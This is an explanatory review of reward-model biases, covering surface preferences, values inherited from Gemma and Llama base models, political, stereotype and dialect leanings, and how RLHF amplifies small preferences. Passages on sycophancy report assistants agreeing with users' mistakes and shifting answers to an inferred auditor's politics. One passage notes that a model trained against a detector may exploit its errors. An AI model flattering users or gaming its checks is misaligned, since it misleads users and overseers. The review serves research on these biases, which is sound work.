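### How a surface preference could change framing

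None of these experiments compared answers about matched organisations or people, so they did not measure a framing tilt. A reward model's preference for a feature such as confident wording would produce a tilt only if it were stronger on some subjects than on others. If it applied equally to every subject, it would just change the assistant's style.

Wang and colleagues measured such a difference for lists. Adding a list to an answer raised the Skywork reward model's score when the user had asked for a how-to guide, but not across a broad mixture of prompts. Bold text raised the score in both cases. Favouring lists only in instructions is sensible, but a reward model that can learn this distinction could also learn a less sensible one.

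The rest of this step is inference. Suppose that in the preference data, accurate answers about southern organisations always contained caveats, while accurate answers about northern organisations only sometimes did. Only the northern comparisons would show that a caveat is worth nothing by itself, so the reward model might give a caveat 0.693 points in answers about southern organisations, as in the table. Given two equally accurate descriptions of the Southern Farmers' Union, the hedged one would then win 67% of the time, compared with 50% for the northern union, even though no rater had treated the unions differently.

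Someone with access to the reward model could test for this by adding the same caveat to answers about both unions and calculating

[r(south, hedged) − r(south, plain)] − [r(north, hedged) − r(north, plain)]

Each bracket compares answers to the same prompt, so any constant added to all southern answers cancels out. If the result averaged over many pairs were near zero, the caveat would be worth the same for both. In the invented case, the result would be 0.693.

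Other surface preferences could affect framing in less obvious ways. A preference for lists may give a small fine for late accounts as much space as a guaranteed milk price, because a list gives every item similar prominence. If most people who ask about the southern union criticise it in their questions, a reward model that favours agreement will favour critical answers about that union. One that favours vague claims over stated doubt might score "the union has faced criticism" above "I don't know whether the complaints were justified". These effects plausibly follow from the measured preferences, but nobody tested for them in these studies.

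Wang and colleagues also caution that an assistant may never learn some of its reward model's preferences. Optimisation can only reinforce wording that the assistant produces, and none of the original answers they sampled for the political prompts had triple spaces. This limit protects against odd spacing more than against framing, because assistants often hedge, make lists and agree with users, so training has many chances to make these habits more common.

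### Values inherited from the underlying language model

The experiments so far changed the answer and measured how the score changed. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at the University of Oxford, were more exhaustive. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, they had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Google's Gemma scored about 256,000 tokens each and those built on Meta's Llama about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

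Reward models with similar training ranked tokens very differently. They also tended to overvalue words common in ordinary text, and gave low scores to the names of some groups of people. When the same developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Across the ten models, the choice of Gemma or Llama accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently they ranked tokens.

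In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a general pattern. They used four Gemma-based and six Llama-based reward models and 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Scoring every token on every prompt would have taken too much computing, so for this test they scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. One sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("friends", "love").

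On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages were about two-fifths of a standard deviation apart. Psychologists would call that a small to medium effect, and the two groups' rankings overlapped a lot. On the negative prompts the pattern reversed, and the Llama-based models ranked communion words higher as answers to "the worst thing". This makes it less likely that Llama-based models simply give agency words high scores whatever the question.

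When Christian and colleagues scored the full vocabulary, both model families favored words about relationships (communion) over words about achievement (agency), but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

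The second dictionary covers five moral themes. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts, so the other four are harder to interpret as evidence of values.

These ten reward models also differed in size and developer. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than eight billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves, comparing the probabilities that a small Gemma and a small Llama model gave to 82 nouns as answers. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions trained only to predict text.

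They also expressed the difference between two language models as a kind of reward. If p is the probability of a word under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, the score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The second factor is positive when Llama makes the word more probable than Gemma does. The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous, so the first factor keeps junk tokens that neither model would produce from dominating the results. Among the roughly 85,500 tokens shared by one pair of small models, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models tested, which ranged from one to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

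### How much preference data it takes to override them

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and preference data for both. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and had each copy score the full vocabulary. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models on agency and communion was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four copies. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

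Both models learned from the preference data. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". Training made the two models' scores more similar, but differences remained.

In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different collection, more data left smaller gaps between Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues estimate that it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference. Which collection they used made little difference.

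That threshold does not necessarily generalise. In an exploratory run, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and persisted with the largest amount of data tested.

Christian and colleagues also tested Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a large gap between the two groups. But these models are weaker evidence about the effect of the amount of data, because their training included a term that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

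The controlled runs show that the starting model matters, but they do not isolate the effect of training on raw text, because they began from instruction-tuned versions that Google and Meta had already post-trained. The evidence for an earlier origin comes from the word probabilities in the versions trained only to predict text, which showed the same split.

One-word answers also differ greatly from the paragraphs that assistants write. The 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but these were high-scoring strings constructed by an automated search, not ordinary prose. Neither study tested whether a Llama-based reward model would favour a description of a farmers' union that stressed the price it won, or a Gemma-based one a description that stressed its support for farming families. Even if the models had these preferences, they might apply them equally to every union.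 The preferences would favour some subjects over others if writers already described some in terms of achievement and others in terms of relationships. Christian and colleagues mention older research that found such a difference in letters of recommendation, which described women as more communal and less agentic than men.

### Corrections

One way to stop a reward model from favouring a feature is to train it on comparisons in which answers with that feature lose. Bharadwaj and colleagues generated answers with more jargon, flattery and so on, labelled them as the worse of the pair, and trained the reward models further on these examples. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so the correction was only partial. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Accuracy on a standard benchmark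 stayed about the same.

Fein and colleagues propose a method that needs no retraining, which they call mechanistic reward shaping. Just before its final layer, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collect this list for many answers that have a feature, such as hedging, and for matching answers that don't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, p, which they scale to length one. They then subtract the part of h that lies along it:

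h′ = h − (p · h)p

The final layer computes the score from h′. Whatever the reward model encoded along that direction can no longer affect the result.

This correction substantially reduced the length preference, both in DeBERTa, which favoured long answers, and in the recent models that penalised them. It also reduced the penalty for expressing doubt in all five models. Each corrected model tended to favour direct wording on questions where it ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording where it did not, which is roughly what a developer would want. The preference for certain answer positions shrank significantly in three models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the corrections and never below 69.3% afterwards.

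The strength of the correction needs to be chosen carefully. In a related test, Fein and colleagues measured whether a reward model favoured "high confidence" labels on correct answers. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between this preference and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Qwen-based model. In a Llama-based model it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because the same directions carried useful information.

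Fein and colleagues could not use the method to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss. They argue that subtracting a single direction cannot remove the preference for particular models' styles either, because style is tied to content and varies with the prompt. A preference for hedging only on some subjects might be similarly hard to remove. Subtracting the average hedging direction would reduce the reward for hedges in general, but the reward model could still treat hedges about southern and northern unions differently.

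Correcting one bias can also introduce another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the Skywork reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same, so the penalty caused the changes.

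Tests on a fixed collection of answers would not reveal this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests can give identical results whether a correction has removed a bias, shifted it to another feature or gone too far. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they reviewed reported the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend checking the answers that the corrected reward model selects or trains an assistant to write, and measuring other features such as confidence and agreement at the same time. Fein and colleagues did part of this for length. When they used the corrected reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

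None of these corrections targeted the values that reward models inherit from their language models. Christian and colleagues suggest filtering the text used to train the language model or changing the mix of preference data, but they tested only the amount and source of the preference data. A developer can also choose a different starting model, although reward models inherited some preference from each of the three model families in the study.

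## Political and social leanings measured in reward models

A preference for caveats or for the word "Freedom" does not by itself favour a party or a group. Researchers have looked for political and social leanings directly by using reward models to score matched political statements, survey answers, stereotypes and dialects. The main political results come from reward models that are now two or three years old.

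### Left and right statements

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that base models leaned somewhat to the right and that post-training moved them to the left. Post-training has several aims, so this finding did not show which part of it caused the shift. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on their own and were apparently the first to find a political lean in them.

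Researchers used GPT-3.5 to write TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, in similar style and length. One pair is about whether the law should require paid family leave (the left-leaning position) or leave it to employers (the right-leaning position). The researchers scored all the statements with three open reward models that other teams had trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was larger in the larger models, but the three also differed in training data and method, so size may not be the reason.

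The lean varied a lot by topic. Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression that estimates how a statement's score depends on the reward model, the topic, the political side, and the combination of topic and side. Adding two of its numbers gives the gap on any topic:

right score − left score = main effect + topic adjustment

The main effect is −0.516, a starting gap in favour of the left. Adding the adjustment for taxation (+0.641) gives a net gap of +0.125, slightly in favour of the right. Adding the adjustment for climate change (−0.855) instead gives a net gap of −1.371, strongly in favour of the left.

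| Topic | Main effect | Topic adjustment | Net gap (right − left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | −0.516 | +0.641 | +0.125 |
| Immigration | −0.516 | +0.167 | −0.349 |
| Labour unions | −0.516 | −0.153 | −0.669 |
| Infrastructure | −0.516 | −0.566 | −1.082 |
| Climate change | −0.516 | −0.855 | −1.371 |

A topic can have a positive adjustment even when left-leaning statements score higher than right-leaning ones. On immigration, for example, the positive adjustment only shrinks the left's lead. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a statement that leads by 1.371 points would win about 80% of comparisons, and one that leads by 0.125 points would win about 53%.

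The small lead for the right on taxation may be chance, because the two estimates behind it have standard errors of 0.139 and 0.182. The regression also pools three reward models, each with its own scale. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores first, the model with the widest range would have influenced these figures most.

### Training on facts alone

Ordinary preference data reflect many subjective judgements, any of which could favour one political side. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: school science questions, claims about people and films drawn from Wikipedia, questions that invite popular misconceptions, and everyday facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini. One science pair set the true statement that the ozone layer protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation against the false statement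 that it protects the earth from pollution.

The researchers built reward models on three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models with public training text. They used four collections of data and trained each of the 12 combinations of size and collection five times, on different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12, left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones. The lean usually grew with model size. This is better evidence about the effect of size than the first experiment provided, because all the models came from one family.

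Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that the factual data might have contained political material, so they searched it with keywords and again with GPT-3.5. About 2% of the misconception questions and less than 1% of the examples in the other collections involved politics. Before training, they had removed the political examples they found, so those examples cannot explain the lean.

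The other possible explanation was wording. If "not" were more common both in false statements and in right-leaning ones, a reward model could learn to score statements containing "not" lower, and so give lower scores to right-leaning statements. To check, the researchers trained a simple model that only counts words and two- or three-word sequences. On the everyday facts, its lean resembled the reward models' lean, so wording may well explain the result for that collection. On the other three collections, there was no clear resemblance.

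Counting short sequences of words would miss broader differences in tone. In several of the sample pairs Fulay and colleagues print, the right-leaning statement objects to a policy that the left-leaning one proposes, for example by calling clean-energy subsidies a waste of money. A reward model that had learned to favour constructive statements over disapproving ones would then lean left on most topics. It might lean right on taxes, where the right proposes cuts. This is speculation, but a researcher could test it by rewriting the pairs so that each side proposes and objects equally often.

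The pairs were also not perfectly matched in strength. A small Gemma model gave the left statements an average 81% probability of being liberal, but gave the right statements an average probability of only 65% of being conservative. Some right statements used language more typical of the left, such as one that defended school choice in terms of families' values and preferences.

The lean could also come from the underlying language model, since reward models inherit some of their preferences from it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning content in the open pre-training and post-training collections it examined. The political stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the resulting models, including most base models. But the correlation does not establish the cause,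 and the study covered language models rather than reward models.

### Bias or accuracy

If one statement in a pair denied that human activity is warming the climate, a truthful reward model should score it lower, so some of the gap that Fulay and colleagues measured might reflect accuracy. They describe a possible tension between making models truthful and making them politically unbiased, and they cite research on how parties' supporters differ in their trust in science and susceptibility to misinformation. But that research is about people, and even if one party's supporters believed more false claims, that would not show that the party's position on family leave was false.

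Most of the sample pairs are about what a government should do. Facts can inform whether employers should set their own leave policies but cannot settle it, and facts about the ozone layer are irrelevant to it. Other pairs mix facts and values. For example, investment in clean energy could create jobs while subsidies for it distort the market, so both statements could be partly true.

The results by topic are evidence against accuracy as the full explanation. If the reward models trained on facts leaned left because the left's statements were more accurate, the gap should be widest where the science is most settled. On climate change, their net gap was only −0.066, close to the main effect of −0.050. Their widest gap was on labour unions, at −0.232, and they leaned right by 0.151 on the death penalty, though neither topic is mainly a scientific question. The ordinary reward models had their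 widest gap on climate change, but their gap on animal rights was almost as wide, at −1.359.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) takes a stronger position, as its title indicates. One argument for this position does not depend on facts. If a developer asks raters to avoid harm, and the raters think it harmful to say that only a man and a woman should marry, they will rate that statement lower. The lean could then be an unintended effect of a deliberate rule. But this does not explain why reward models trained on science questions lean left, and the results on taxation and the death penalty are hard to reconcile with inevitability.

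A better test would have fact-checkers with different politics sort the TwinViews pairs by whether the evidence favours one statement. A gap that appeared only in pairs where it does would look like accuracy. If the gap also appeared where both statements were true or where the disagreement was purely about values, it would be a political preference, which some people might still defend, but not on grounds of truth.

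### Whose survey answers the scores resemble

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle compared reward models with groups of people instead of with political positions. The study used seven open reward models and 493 questions from American opinion surveys, together with the answers of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. Each reward model scored every answer option for a question, and Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

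share of an option = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all options

The next step was to compare these shares with the share of a group's members who chose each option. The agreement score runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. It depends on how much of one set of shares would have to move to other options, and how far, to match the other.

The seven reward models ranked the groups in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models (1 would mean identical orders). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 and people who identified with neither main party also ranked well, while groups with more extreme ideologies ranked worse. The models' rankings were most alike for income (0.91) and party (0.83) and much less alike for region (0.45) and education (0.42), so the result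 about less educated Southerners is less secure than the overall correlation suggests.

This result need not contradict the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found. The choice of reward models cannot fully explain the difference between the findings, because both studies included one called UltraRM. But a reward model can favour left-leaning answers and still match a politically mixed group best. Suppose a question has four options, ordered from left to right, and a reward model scores them 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The table compares its shares with those of three invented groups.

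| | Most left | Fairly left | Fairly right | Most right | Agreement with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 33% | 27% | 22% | 18% | |
| Mixed group | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.98 |
| Strongly left group | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.73 |
| Strongly right group | 5% | 5% | 20% | 70% | 0.57 |

The reward model gives its highest score to the most left-leaning option, so it would lean left on a test like TwinViews. But its scores are close together, so its shares are spread over all four options, as are the mixed group's answers. Groups with strong views on either side therefore cannot match it well. This might be why people with more extreme ideologies ranked worse, though Elle did not check whether the best-matched groups were simply those with the most varied opinions.

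The surveys also covered subjects such as science and personal relationships, where matching Southerners' answers doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with conservative policies. Elle also tried adding a description of a group to the prompt to see whether the reward model would match that group better. The description made little difference, and most models matched the group better without it.

Measurements of assistants can disagree in the same way. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), for example, GPT-3.5 responded in opposite directions to two statements about government assistance from different questionnaires. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested assistants on Swiss politics. In 48 referendums, Grok voted yes only three times and Mistral's model eight times. The paper attributes this to an aversion to change rather than ideology, since a no vote can favour either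 side depending on the proposal. A reward model could similarly seem political because of a general tendency, such as scoring objections lower.

### Newer evidence

As of October 2026, no repeat of the TwinViews test on current reward models appears to have been published. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) comes closest. It found that reward models favoured answers with secular values over those with traditional ones. They preferred more liberal positions on abortion and homosexuality, less emphasis on authority and obedience, and less national pride. These results are consistent with a left lean on social questions but are not evidence about taxes or other economic questions. The reward models also tended to give more weight to style than to values, so an answer's length or confidence could outweigh its position.

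Recent tests of reward models often leave out politics. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases in reward models and in language models used as judges, including racial and gender bias but not political bias. Even strong models, such as a recent Skywork reward model, were highly susceptible to several of the 12.

Studies of assistants are more recent, but they cannot isolate the reward model. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left on three questionnaires. Their answers moved right when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. The reward model could have contributed to the initial lean, the tendency to accommodate the user, or both, but so could example answers or the base model.

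The evidence that larger models lean further left has also become more mixed. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports that assistants' left lean increases with their number of parameters. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right news articles to summarise and found no such pattern. Small Qwen2.5 models leaned left in their summaries, but the largest leaned centre-right, and larger Gemma 3 models were also to the right of smaller ones. The largest Pythia model that Fulay and colleagues used had 6.9 billion parameters, so their finding may not extend to much larger reward models.

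### Stereotypes that cancel in the average

Elle also tested for stereotypes, giving each short context a stereotypical and a non-stereotypical continuation. For a man described as an Arab from the Middle East, one continuation calls him a pacifist and the other says he is probably a terrorist. UltraRM consistently scored the stereotypical continuations higher, while several other reward models showed no clear preference.

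In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) used the same collection, StereoSet, to test 27 models, of which 16 were dedicated reward models and 11 were assistants trained with DPO, which can also score answers. They analysed five reward models in detail and measured preference as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of pairs in which a model scored the non-stereotypical continuation higher. Zero means an even split, and a negative value means the model more often scored the stereotypical continuation higher.

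An eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model had an overall value of −0.037, almost exactly even. Converting its log-odds back into shares shows why.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Non-stereotypical continuation scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

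The model favoured stereotypes about gender and profession but avoided those about race. These differences nearly cancelled out, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed them. The model also tended to avoid stereotypes about religion, but 78 pairs are too few to rule out chance.

The gender and profession results held up in the larger group. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the opposite. The race results were less consistent. Seven models favoured stereotypes, and the seven that avoided them were also the highest-ranked on the original RewardBench. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not gender and occupational ones. However, the link with benchmark rank came mainly from differences between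 families of base models and disappeared within families, so the base model may matter as much as the preference data.

WinoGender, another test of gender bias, gave different results from StereoSet. It uses sentences about people in various occupations and changes only the pronoun, so its pairs are close to the matched pairs needed to detect a framing tilt. The reward model ArmoRM scored the male and female versions higher about equally often, although it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet. The Skywork model favoured male pronouns, with log-odds of −1.012, while two others favoured female ones. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the text weakened Skywork's preference to −0.440.

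Avoiding stereotypes can also make answers less relevant. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared each stereotypical continuation with one unrelated to the context. Four of the five models scored the stereotypical continuation higher in 87 to 95% of pairs, presumably because it at least made sense. The exception, InternLM2-7B, was also the best at avoiding stereotypes, and it scored the irrelevant continuation higher in 56% of pairs. Its apparent fairness depended heavily on the prompt, since with the explicit instruction it behaved like the others and slightly favoured stereotypes overall.

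The StereoSet continuations make different claims about a person, so these results are only indirect evidence about framing.

### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) varied the dialect of a text rather than the people it describes. They tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and on the mainstream English associated with white Americans. They converted prompts and answers from RewardBench into African American Language using rules that speakers had checked. After the conversion, the models agreed with the benchmark's preferred answers less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

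In one case, a user asked for help interpreting blood test results. A reward model favoured the answer that recommended seeing a health professional when the answers were in mainstream English, but favoured the one that offered to read the results when they were converted to African American Language. Reward models trained mostly on mainstream English may be worse at judging other dialects. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in preference datasets, which supports this explanation.

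All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream version of a text higher than its converted version. But automatic conversion can produce unnatural sentences, which a reward model might score lower in any dialect. On texts that people had written, mainly social media posts and transcribed speech paired with mainstream translations, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference. Reward models usually score responses to prompts, and these texts had no prompts, so neither comparison is decisive.

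The reward models also favoured answers in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. Training an assistant with such a reward model would encourage it to answer in mainstream English whatever dialect the user writes in. Some speakers may want that, since a machine imitating their dialect could seem mocking, while others may feel that the assistant is correcting them. Mire and colleagues recommend asking the communities concerned what they prefer.

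## How training enlarges and spreads a small reward preference

A reward model that slightly prefers one framing can produce an assistant that uses that framing almost every time. How far the preference grows depends largely on how strongly the developer penalises the assistant for departing from its starting model. A rewarded habit can also spread to prompts where nobody rewarded it, as OpenAI found when its models began mentioning goblins.

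### The formula for the optimisation step

The penalty in the optimisation step is β times a measure of how far the assistant has moved from its starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the assistant's answers. Here π is the probability that the assistant gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives it. For a prompt x and an answer y with score r(x,y), the exact solution is

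π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so a final scaling makes the probabilities add up to 100%. A large β keeps the assistant close to its starting model, and a small β lets the reward dominate. (Some papers multiply by β instead of dividing, which reverses its meaning.)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to put the Southern Farmers' Union's fine first or last. The reward model gives fine-first answers a lead of 0.405, the gap that a 60–40 split among raters produces. With β = 1, the odds of putting the fine first are exp(0.405), or 1.5 to 1, so the assistant does it 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With the same raters but β = 0.1, the odds are exp(4.05), or about 57 to 1, and the assistant puts the fine first about 98% of the time.

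The result also depends on the starting model's habits:

| Starting model puts the fine first | Assistant with β = 1 | Assistant with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

Optimisation can also enlarge a difference in how an assistant treats two subjects. The invented reward model in an earlier section added 0.693 points for a caveat in answers about southern organisations and nothing in answers about northern ones. If the starting model hedges in half its answers about each, training with β = 1 will raise the southern rate to 67%, and training with β = 0.1 will raise it to 99.9%. The northern rate will stay at 50% in both cases.

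Rejection sampling can enlarge a preference too, because it uses only the order of the scores. If the assistant writes four descriptions that differ only in where the fine appears, there is a 94% chance that at least one puts it first. Rejection sampling will then select a fine-first description, however small its lead in score. With eight descriptions, the chance is 99.6%.

### Why real training departs from the formula

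These calculations assume that the reward model captures the raters' split exactly and that the framings do not differ in any other way. They also assume that the assistant can learn any mixture of answers to each prompt, and that training continues until it finds the best mixture. Real reward models learn from limited data, and developers often stop training early. An assistant uses the same weights for every prompt, so training cannot adjust its answers about one union without affecting its other answers.

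Departures from the formula don't always make the result milder. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very simple models, which choose each token based only on the previous one, to produce valid outputs. Under strong optimisation, nearly all outputs became valid but their variety collapsed. Other models of the same kind could have come closer to the ideal distribution than the trained ones did.

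The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, and reward models' scales differ enormously. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested a reward model that scored sound advice about 37 points above harmful advice on average. After brief extra training on politeness, the gap fell to about three points. The same β would therefore allow much stronger optimisation with the original scores than with the later ones.

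A preference can change direction as the penalty weakens. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a trait becomes more common only if answers with it have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than answers without it. When β is small, this average depends heavily on the highest scores. Suppose all fine-last answers score 0.3, while 90% of fine-first answers score 0 and the other 10% score 1. Fine-last answers have the higher average score, and with β = 1 the assistant puts the fine first only 46% of the time, down from 50%. With β = 0.1, the fine-first answers that score 1 dominate the average, and the assistant puts the fine first 99% of the time.

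Shapira and colleagues tested how optimisation affects sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistake. For each question containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets of ordinary answers. As the sets grew, agreement rose on the questions where the scores had favoured it and fell on the others.

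Optimisation enlarges any preference the reward model has, including one for correcting people. It can also reduce a slant. For example, the assistant Tam studied avoided the partisan completions that its base model produced.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the assistant virtually disregards a minority's preference. In its simplest example, there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the assistant earns the highest average reward by giving the first answer every time.

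A penalty reduces this effect, but the assistant can still collapse if the penalty's weight, β, is small. Xiao and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.1, a preference above 70% becomes one above 99%. The starting model can also cause collapse, because the formula multiplies by its probabilities. If the starting model almost never gives an answer, the assistant may rarely give it either, even if most raters prefer it. Both problems remain even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

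*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, every answer the starting model can give keeps a probability above zero. This prevents collapse in a strict sense, but a framing could still appear only once in a million answers.

Xiao and colleagues looked for collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared the answers' probabilities under the starting model. One answer was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks with length. These results are weak evidence that a framing would collapse, because thousands of different texts can put the fine first, and their combined probability may be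 substantial even if each one is very improbable.

They also acknowledge a possible defence of a β below one. Real reward models are imperfect, so dividing their scores by β may bring the scores closer to people's preferences. But with β = 0.1, this defence would require the original scores to be about ten times too close together.

### Proposed remedies

The remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose is preference matching. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, −log π, which makes the solution

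π(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x,y))

The starting model no longer appears in the formula, and a 60–40 preference produces the two framings 60% and 40% of the time. When the bonus applied to every answer, the trained model produced poor text, in one case repeating the word "thank" over and over. This is possibly because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible answers, and the formula gives each of them some probability. The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest.

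This version reduced mismatch with the reward model's preferences, as measured by Xiao and colleagues, by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B compared with standard training. The Llama answers also became more than twice as long and, by a standard measure of text quality, somewhat less natural. Even a perfect match would keep a 60–40 lean in the reward model's preferences. Xiao and colleagues intend the method only for questions without a single correct answer.

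*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare outcomes earn more. A developer could also raise β, but this can reduce performance. When *PrAg-PO* (2026) tried a comparatively strong penalty of 0.04 in mathematics training, collapse came later but accuracy was substantially lower.

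Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points for the unwanted trait itself. They derive the smallest deduction that keeps optimisation from making the trait more common than in the starting model. In the farmers' union example, that deduction is 0.405 points for putting the fine first, and it restores the even split. However, this method would also preserve any tilt the starting model already had.

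The deduction requires a program that can detect the trait in every training answer. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model can convey a stance through selective framing, which makes neutrality hard to distinguish from mild endorsement. An assistant trained against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the deduction, though earlier work had reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty.

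### The goblin case

The best documented example of an accidental reward preference spreading through a commercial assistant is nonpolitical. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

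A larger increase followed with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where mentions of the creatures were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI would have expected a more even spread if the model had simply picked up an internet trend.

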